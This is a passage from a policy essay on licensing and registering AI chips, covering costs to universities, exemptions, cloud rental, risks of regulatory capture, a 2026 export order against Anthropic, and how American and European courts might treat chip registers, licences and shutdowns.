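Compliance has a large fixed cost, since somebody has to learn the rules whether a university owns 64 chips or 6,400. If a university with 64 chips hired one compliance officer for $120,000 a year and spread the price of the chips over five years, the officer would add about 28 per cent to their annual cost. For a company with 100,000 H100s, the same officer would add less than 0.02 per cent.

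The burden would be heavier for poorer universities. Allen and Taufer compared spending on computing research at 146 leading research universities. The median university spent $6.1 million a year in states that qualify for a federal programme because they win little research money, and $14.9 million in the other states. The same officer would cost 2 per cent of the smaller budget and 0.8 per cent of the larger. Allen and Taufer add that professors at universities that lack administrators do the administrative work themselves and have less time for research. They were writing about grants, but the same people would have to do export paperwork.

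Small groups outside universities might have no administration. A non-profit with ten researchers and 64 chips would have to register under the treaty just as the department would, but without a university's lawyers or export-control office to help.

### Forecast harm and measured harm

In the best-known warning about harm to American universities, Brookings predicted in September 2024 that if the government put a wide range of advanced AI under export control, universities would be "forced to dramatically scale back their AI research". Universities could avoid deemed exports by setting up separate laboratories for students with the right citizenship, but Brookings considered this impractical for most of them and bad policy, since many foreign graduates stay in the United States for decades and found companies there.

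Brookings was referring to two bills, the House bill on remote access and the ENFORCE Act, which a House committee approved by 43 votes to 3 in May 2024. The ENFORCE Act would have let the government require licences to export AI systems that posed a serious security risk or that someone could foreseeably modify to pose one. Brookings thought this definition could arguably cover most advanced AI, including image recognition, which both doctors and armies use.

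The ENFORCE Act was the greater danger to university research. The other bill's ban on renting chips to organisations in China would not by itself have stopped a Chinese student in Boston from using them. The ENFORCE Act's licences for AI systems could have restricted that student's work, because sharing a model's weights or code with the student might have counted as a controlled export. Neither bill became law, and BIS has removed its own control on model weights, which it never enforced. The Brookings forecast therefore remains untested, because its conditions have not been met.

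BIS's November rule is also narrower than Brookings had feared. It has been in force for less than three weeks, which is too short to measure its effects on research. Universities can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and those in the five newly controlled countries have the most reason to object.

#### Researchers abroad

The evidence of costs is better for China. At the resale markups that Epoch AI reports, a department there might pay $3.3 million to $4.4 million for 64 H100s instead of $2.2 million. It would also have trouble getting warranty repairs.

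C4ADS traced purchases of restricted chips to Chinese universities. These purchases show that researchers there want hardware they can't easily buy legally, but not how much research the controls prevented. American officials also intend the controls to hinder some of this research, because they believe that China's civilian universities help its armed forces.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, a respondent from Oman said chips were hard to find in the Middle East. BIS had begun requiring licences for Oman six months earlier, but the respondent did not blame the rule, and chips were scarce almost everywhere at the time. Licences can cause delays, as BIS's backlog in 2025 showed. If a university in São Paulo has a three-year grant and waits six months for its chips, it loses a sixth of the grant period.

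#### What fewer chips would mean for research

American academics were short of chips for reasons unrelated to licensing, mainly a lack of money. Any harm from licensing would come on top of that shortage, and the size of the harm would depend on how much having fewer chips hinders research.

The studies disagree somewhat. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that projects with more computing power were more likely to appear at top venues. Chen and colleagues found only a weak link with later influence. The fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of the computing capacity that authors reported, but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as topic and year, ten times as much hardware went with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. On that estimate, halving a group's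 chips would lower its ranking by about

3.52 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

An older CSET survey also suggests that AI research depends on more than chips. Of the roughly four hundred AI researchers surveyed, more named talent than computing power as an important factor in a project's success.

These results probably understate the harm, because Chen and colleagues could count only published papers, not experiments that nobody attempted for lack of chips. Researchers with more hardware may differ from others in ways the adjustments missed, so the calculation is only an illustration.

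Khandelwal and colleagues use CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text, as an example of what the field can lose. When CLIP was released, researchers credited much of its success to a new training objective. It took three years for more careful experiments to show that the objective deserved less credit. Khandelwal and colleagues think university laboratories are the ideal place for such checks, but these require training models from scratch, which takes more chips than most academics have.

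### Exemptions and research licences

The simplest remedy is to exempt small buyers. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have allowed each recipient 26.9 million TPP per year, 26 times what the example department owns. Harvard's A100s, H100s and H200s total about 13.5 million TPP, so a foreign university could have bought a similar cluster in one year under the exception.

A national research programme could still have exceeded the limit. Khandelwal and colleagues mention a Swiss initiative that would soon give the country's universities 10,000 H100s to share. Switzerland was not among the eighteen favoured allies, and buying that many chips under the exemption would have taken six years. The allowance would also have covered fewer chips as they became faster, since it was enough for 1,700 H100s but only about 750 B200s.

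Since BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, nobody knows how well the allowance would have worked. Smugglers could have abused it by setting up fake research institutes. Officials would also have had to decide whether to count a university as one recipient or count each of its laboratories separately. BIS could still offer a smaller allowance in the five newly controlled countries, such as 100 H100s per university per year. That would cover the department in São Paulo while limiting what any one fake institute could obtain.

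An exemption is riskier under a treaty that tries to stop all large training runs. The table shows how long the largest exempt cluster, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would take to reach the treaty's cap.

| Largest exempt cluster | Who would escape registration | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | A few researchers | 1,800 days |
| 64 H100s | The example department | 450 days |
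| 248 H100s | Stanford's Marlowe | 117 days |
| 1,000 H100s | Probably Harvard's Kempner cluster | 29 days |

Exempting the department would cut the margin from five years to 15 months. Inspectors might accept that, because a university cluster is hard to hide and its users would notice if one job occupied it for 15 months. Exempting Harvard would remove nearly all the margin, so the largest academic clusters would have to register under almost any version of the treaty.

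A government could also issue a general research licence. A university would apply once, name a responsible official and then buy and use chips up to a limit without further permission. This would reduce paperwork, but regulators would have to decide who counts as a researcher. Limiting the licence to accredited universities would exclude independent non-profits, while opening it to anyone with a research project would include most AI companies.

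The treaty raises a harder problem because it would restrict some of the research itself. Barnett would limit work that improves AI's general abilities or makes it easier to spread training over many sites, and suggests that governments could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. The limits might cover a study by Khandelwal and colleagues, who worked out how to train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days on four A100s, with about a third of the chip-days its developers had used. Barnett wants the restrictions to be narrow but doesn't settle their exact scope, which would matter more to many academics than having to register their chips.

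### Public clusters as a substitute

Governments can also compensate researchers by giving them time on public clusters. A public cluster is easy to inspect, and a small college can use it without hiring anyone to maintain the hardware. One professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming graphics cards. Time on a public cluster would be a clear improvement for that professor.

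So far, public computing has mostly benefited universities that were already better equipped. According to Allen and Taufer, universities in the top research category accounted for about 71 per cent of users and roughly three-quarters of computing time on the NSF's shared national resources from 2014 to 2023. The NSF's main programme for allocating that time, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current funding award ends in 2027. How the permanent NAIRR will work is still being decided.

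Public computing clusters would be a poor reason to accept strict licensing before they exist. A committee also has to choose which projects can use them. Researchers it rejects today can still buy or borrow a few chips, but they would have fewer alternatives if licensing stopped small groups from buying hardware.

### Renting instead of owning

Barnett proposes restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promoting access through the cloud instead. Chips would then stay in a few large data centres, where governments could find them if they later decided to restrain AI. Small users would still have access to computing power, but on machines owned by others.

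Universities hold a tiny share of the world's chips, but Barnett is concerned about the absolute number outside easily monitored sites. A thousand departments with 64 H100s each would have 64,000, or 0.4 per cent of the world's stock. If combined efficiently, these chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours. That would require much better methods of training over ordinary networks, and either the cooperation of all thousand departments or a very large theft.

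The main loss to a laboratory that had to rent chips instead of buying them would be money. In 2024, a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. For 64 chips, buying would cost less than $1.6 million and renting about $5.2 million. Electricity would add little to the cost of buying, since each machine draws at most about 6.5 kilowatts and five years of continuous use would cost roughly $43,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Buying also requires space, cooling and technicians, and other cloud companies may charge less than Amazon.

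Renting can be cheaper for a group that needs chips only now and then. If it could pay Amazon's reserved price for just the hours it used, it would break even with buying at

200,000 / 650,000 ≈ 31 per cent

of the five years. A shared university cluster is usually busier than that. Some respondents to the survey waited two or three days for a turn, and longer before conference deadlines.

The way universities pay for research makes the switch harder. In the same survey, 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. A department can buy chips with one grant and keep using them after it ends, but it has to keep paying for cloud computing. In the 2025 fiscal year the NSF funded only 19 per cent of proposals, down from 26 per cent the year before, so a group could easily lose its computing power between grants. Subsidised cloud credits would help, provided the government kept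 paying for them.

A laboratory would also lose control of the machine. The cloud provider could change the hardware in the middle of an experiment or close the account, and a hospital's research partner may not be allowed to put patient data in a commercial cloud. Some engineers also have to open the hardware itself to test whether a tamper-proof enclosure works or whether an attacker can extract a chip's secret key. Making it harder for small buyers to purchase chips could therefore hold back the independent testing that location checks and built-in locks need most.

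University-owned clusters are a compromise. Stanford has put 248 H100s in a single system for more than 190 groups, and a government could track that system far more easily than 190 separate purchases. The university keeps control and avoids the cloud company's markup. CENIC AIR would fit this approach less well, because its campuses share management but keep the machines at more than 20 sites. Barnett's rule could allow sales to institutions above a certain size and make exceptions for hardware research, but a small college or non-profit would then have to find a larger partner willing to share.

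## Who would gain power, and what does the law allow?

If small buyers have to get their computing power through a larger partner, that partner gains power over them. Officials who decide which buyers may have chips gain even more power. Critics of licensing object to both, and opponents of an American scheme would probably raise similar objections in court.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

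Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licensing in a 2023 article, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, in AI as Normal Technology. They expected that if only licensed companies could build state-of-the-art models, a handful of firms would supply everyone else. Thousands of apps would then share one model's security flaws, and employers using the same hiring model could all reject the same applicant. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw AI companies' lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

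Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that a company holding a model's weights can study it, modify it and use it to build the next one, while its customers get only a restricted service. A regulator that insisted on preventing all misuse would have to ban open models, because nobody can control what people do with published weights. Howard thought the board issuing the licences would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and so an obvious target for capture.

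These arguments are about licences for models. Requiring licences for chips would not stop anyone from publishing a model, but fewer groups might be able to train one worth publishing.

How much a licence favours large companies depends mostly on its threshold. Suppose approval costs $10 million in audits, security and legal fees. At the rental prices of November 2026, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $220 million, so approval would add less than 5 per cent to the cost. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.2 million, so approval would cost more than four times as much as the run.

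Supporters of regulation therefore want to cover only the largest developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI companies themselves instead of particular models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) prefers compute thresholds combined with other measures, and says that updating the thresholds is perhaps the most important part of a law. But updates could bring back the original problem, because lowering the threshold would bring smaller developers under the law.

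The harm also depends on how competitive the market would be without licensing. Salib (2026) counts about three companies in the market for frontier models but argues that AI is not a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can serve everyone most cheaply. If that is right, a licensing requirement that kept out a fourth or fifth company could do lasting damage to competition. If AI is a natural monopoly, the market would become concentrated anyway, and licensing would contribute less to the problem.

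#### Evidence from other licensed industries

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing as models for approving AI. The first two have had different results for competition. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners, though the cost of developing one would keep most companies out even without certification. The drug industry still has many small biotechnology firms, but they often sell a promising drug to a larger company, or partner with one, before the most expensive trials. An AI licence might similarly let start-ups survive while making them depend on the largest developers.

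As Morrison Foerster explains, the November 2026 chip-licensing rule exempts American-owned buyers in the five newly controlled countries. The government may have good security reasons for trusting American companies more, but the exemption still gives them a commercial advantage that doesn't depend on compliance costs.

### What companies have asked for

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how companies and sincere campaigners can support the same regulation for different reasons. Economists call this "Bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that benefited from bans on selling alcohol. The companies' lobbying in 2025 and 2026 only partly fits this pattern.

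OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called for a new agency to license AI. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) judged that proposal impractical and anti-competitive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI instead wanted Congress to write recent state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and bar the states from making their own. OpenAI also wanted a stronger federal centre for testing frontier models. A single national rule would be convenient for OpenAI, but it isn't a licence that keeps competitors out.

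Anthropic has lobbied for tighter chip controls. In a policy paper of May 2026, quoted by Backer (2026), it said it was "essential" for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of governments like China's. Jones (2026) considers this partly corporate positioning, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. Jones also questions Anthropic's claim of an elevenfold American lead in compute, which assumes that Huawei produces only 2 to 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. That assumption looks reasonable, since the Institute for Progress forecasts 2 per cent or less. Jones's better argument is that Chinese developers can make up for some of the shortage with more efficient methods.

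Chipmakers have mostly lobbied against restrictions that would reduce their sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the AI Diffusion Rule and compulsory tracking, and Nvidia helped defeat the GAIN AI Act. Anthropic, however, supports rules that would hold back its foreign competitors.

Howard now worries more about what the leading laboratories do with their own models. In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), Howard objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. A register of chips would not affect that advantage, which comes from access to the model.

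### What officials could do with a register or a lock

Kapoor and Narayanan have also shifted their attention from companies to the state. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call chip export controls "a modest intervention", but they expect that a serious attempt to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would require ever more control. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so officials would have to restrict open models too, and then perhaps research. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop. They would rather improve defences, such as by securing hospitals' computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

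A chip register could expand in the same way. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose recording each chip's owner, transfers, location and declared purpose. Officials could use this record to learn which companies were expanding and what they planned to do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends a fairly low threshold, partly because registration would make it easier to "extend additional oversight to these chips later". Civil libertarians fear this kind of expansion, though it would be useful if small clusters turned out to be dangerous.

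Low thresholds also require more intrusive searches. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but finding those with fewer than 100 could be difficult. To enforce its limit of 16, governments would search chip distributors' sales and financial records and interview technicians. Howard quotes Yonadav Shavit, who designed an early scheme for monitoring chips, as warning that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing "individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which Shavit considered highly unacceptable.

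#### The order against Anthropic

The American government can quickly use a licence requirement against a single company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

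The government and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order.

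Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce had authorised release to specific trusted partners by the end of June. The restrictions were temporary. In July the head of BIS told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

This does not prove favouritism, because the government may have had a real security concern. But Commerce acted without a published standard, and outsiders could not check whether it was treating Anthropic like its competitors. A watchdog group has since sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If chips had built-in locks, an official could stop a company's computers by not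 renewing its permits.

### Safeguards and their gaps

An independent regulator would make it harder for a president to reward friends and punish critics. Leicht's *Locked Down* goes further and proposes dividing control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. BIS is a poor model for an independent regulator because other parts of the executive wrote its November rule. A new agency would have the same weakness if the president could dismiss its leaders at will. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants officials to base any decision to block a model on a third party's assessment, but a law would still have to specify who chooses and pays the assessor.

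Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from ordinary judicial review, so a domestic licence would need its own appeals process. That process would help only if it were quick. If an official stopped 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and the company won its appeal after six months, it would still have lost computing time worth about $3.1 billion at November's rental price. Dean Ball similarly argues, in a June 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up.

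Regulators could also collect less data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends monitoring only the highest-risk chips, exempting gaming cards, and setting legal limits on what the government may do. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, would let chips report whether a training run had passed a threshold, but not what data it used. They would also allow snapshots of the model's weights, a large exception because the weights are a developer's most valuable secret.

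Officials may later want to use the data or the mechanism for something else. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 the FBI demanded Apple's help unlocking a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so the courts never settled whether it could force Apple to help.

Shared control of the keys is a limited safeguard, because a minority of key-holders could still stop the chips by refusing to sign. Three agencies that answer to the same president would also do little to check one another. Engineers could instead guard against arbitrary shutdowns by designing chips to keep running unless several independent bodies agreed to stop them, but this design would not stop a smuggled chip that never received the order.

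### Which existing powers could reach hardware?

The Institute for Law & AI reviewed American law and concluded that a full system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation. Several existing powers could support parts of such a system.

| Power | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | License chips going abroad or changing hands there | Misses domestic sales between Americans |
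| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Regulate or prohibit deals involving a foreign country or national | Needs an emergency that comes largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Make companies report chips and clusters | Collects information only |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Allocate chips to companies that meet conditions | No president has allocated goods this way since the Cold War |
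| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize certain electronic devices in a war or emergency | Never used, and may not cover data centres |
| Conditions on federal money | Make contractors and grant recipients report chip purchases | Misses anyone who declines the money |

Export control is the most flexible of these, because BIS can act by letter without first publishing a rule. But the Anthropic order may have gone beyond what the law allows. An expert cited by the Miami Herald said it was the first use of the 2018 Act's power to control emerging technologies. Other experts pointed out that users reach these models over a network, which export rules do not normally control. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis for the order plausible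 but thinks Congress should set standards and a process.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act was the legal basis for Executive Order 14110's plan to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The act would not authorize the same identity check on an American start-up renting computing power from an American company.

Lawyers disagree about relying on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure supplies for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI considers the public arguments against using it to require the reports in Executive Order 14110 "legally dubious", though it calls permanent reporting in peacetime unusual. Mark and Scher think the risk of losing in court is too high to rely on the Act. Both positions are reasonable if they apply to different measures. Section 705 expressly lets the president collect information,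 which supports a register, but a licence would depend on interpreting the Act's power to allocate scarce goods as a power to decide who may train AI. Congress last renewed the Act in 2019, extending it until September 2025, so any new use would also depend on a later extension.

### Would a hardware law survive in court?

The United States has no domestic chip licence, so its courts have not ruled on one. The ratings below are rough judgements based on court decisions about other subjects.

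| Objection | Register | Licence to own or use chips | Forced shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency lacks the power, under existing law | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Agency lacks the power, under a clear new law | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Speech | Weak | Weak to moderate | Moderate if aimed at particular developers |
| Search | Weak for reports, moderate for inspections | Moderate if it requires constant monitoring | Weak |
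| Taking of property | Weak | Weak for new chips, moderate for old ones | Moderate to strong |

#### Limits on agency power

An agency that tried to create a chip licence under an old law would probably lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher have no doubt that *West Virginia* would apply to AI licensing, and they are very likely right, because the licence would cover an industry's most important machines.

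A new statute that explicitly authorized an agency to license hardware would remove most of this objection. Courts can strike down rules they find arbitrary, so the agency would still have to justify any FLOP threshold with evidence that nobody has yet.

The slow pace of rulemaking is another problem. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment 60 and a final review another 90. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall more than threefold in those 240 days. Congress could allow faster updates, but affected companies would then have less chance to object.

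#### Speech

The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to licensing models than to licensing chips. Mark and Scher say it doesn't cover hardware. They think it probably protects the algorithms engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which people can't read as a message. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) also treats weights mainly as instructions to a machine.

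Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, according to ML Strategies (2025), but one trial judge's ruling doesn't settle the question.

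Courts could treat a restriction on chips as a restriction on what people say with them. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press. A licence required for every large cluster, whether it runs chatbots or weather forecasts, would be fairly safe from a challenge based on that ruling. A licence required only for developers of language models would be less safe, and an order to shut down a developer whose models had offended the government would be at serious risk of being struck down.

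A licence could survive even if courts treated it as a restriction on speech. Mark and Scher list the safeguards courts would look for: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) recommends building such protections into any licence for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. A chip licence could include the same protections with little added burden.

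A register raises the narrower issue that forcing a company to disclose facts can also restrict its speech. The AI company xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to describe their training data, and Lawfare expects the case to affect other transparency laws. Requiring a list of serial numbers and addresses should be easier to defend than requiring a description of how a company trains its models.

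#### Search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, including those of business premises, but a duty to file reports has strong legal support. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. Those duties resemble the ones that a register would place on chip sellers and cloud providers.

Surprise inspections are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It did not object to requiring hotels to keep the registers. The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing, but was reluctant to add hotels. A chip law could keep most of the surprise by letting inspectors get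 a warrant quickly and without notifying the owner.

Constant monitoring from inside the chip would be harder to defend than a yearly report, especially if the monitoring showed what customers were doing. A company could agree to monitoring as a condition of its licence, but courts might not accept that consent if the company had no other lawful way to use its chips.

#### Taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. A register does not take any property, and a licence for future purchases leaves buyers free to spend their money elsewhere. Courts also usually give regulators wide latitude, even when a rule makes property less valuable.

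A company forced to shut down chips it had bought lawfully could seek compensation. At the H100's launch price, 100,000 of them cost $3.4 billion. The company would have a strong claim if officials carried the chips away, because in 2015 the Supreme Court ordered compensation for raisin growers whose crops the government had required them to hand over. The claim would be less certain if officials left the chips in place but stopped issuing permits. Judges would then weigh the owner's losses and reasonable expectations against the purpose of the order. The Court has held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking that requires compensation, which would help the government defend a temporary pause.

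An owner who wins such a claim normally gets money instead of an order to switch the chips back on, so these claims are more likely to make a shutdown expensive than to prevent it. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by promising compensation in advance, but compensating the owners of the large clusters that a pause would mainly target would cost a lot.

State laws add little protection against the federal government. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits state and local restrictions on people's use of computers, but a valid federal statute would override it.

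### The European contrast

The European Union passed a new law instead of relying on old ones. Its AI Act sets an explicit compute threshold, and a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. If a model poses a serious risk, the European Commission can order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. American agencies have no comparable statute for AI models in general, which is partly why the Commerce Department had to use export law against Anthropic.

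A European chip licence would need new legislation, since the AI Act does not regulate buying or owning hardware. Judges would test it against the rights to property and to conduct a business in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They would mainly ask whether the burden was proportionate to the risk, so requiring large clusters to be registered would be much easier to justify than requiring a permit for 16 chips.

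European governments may also distrust a system that depends on Washington. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission, which complained that Executive Order 14110 would help in "reinforcing American dominance" by slowing foreign development. That order only required reports and identity checks, so France would have much more to object to if Washington held the keys to a lock on AI chips.
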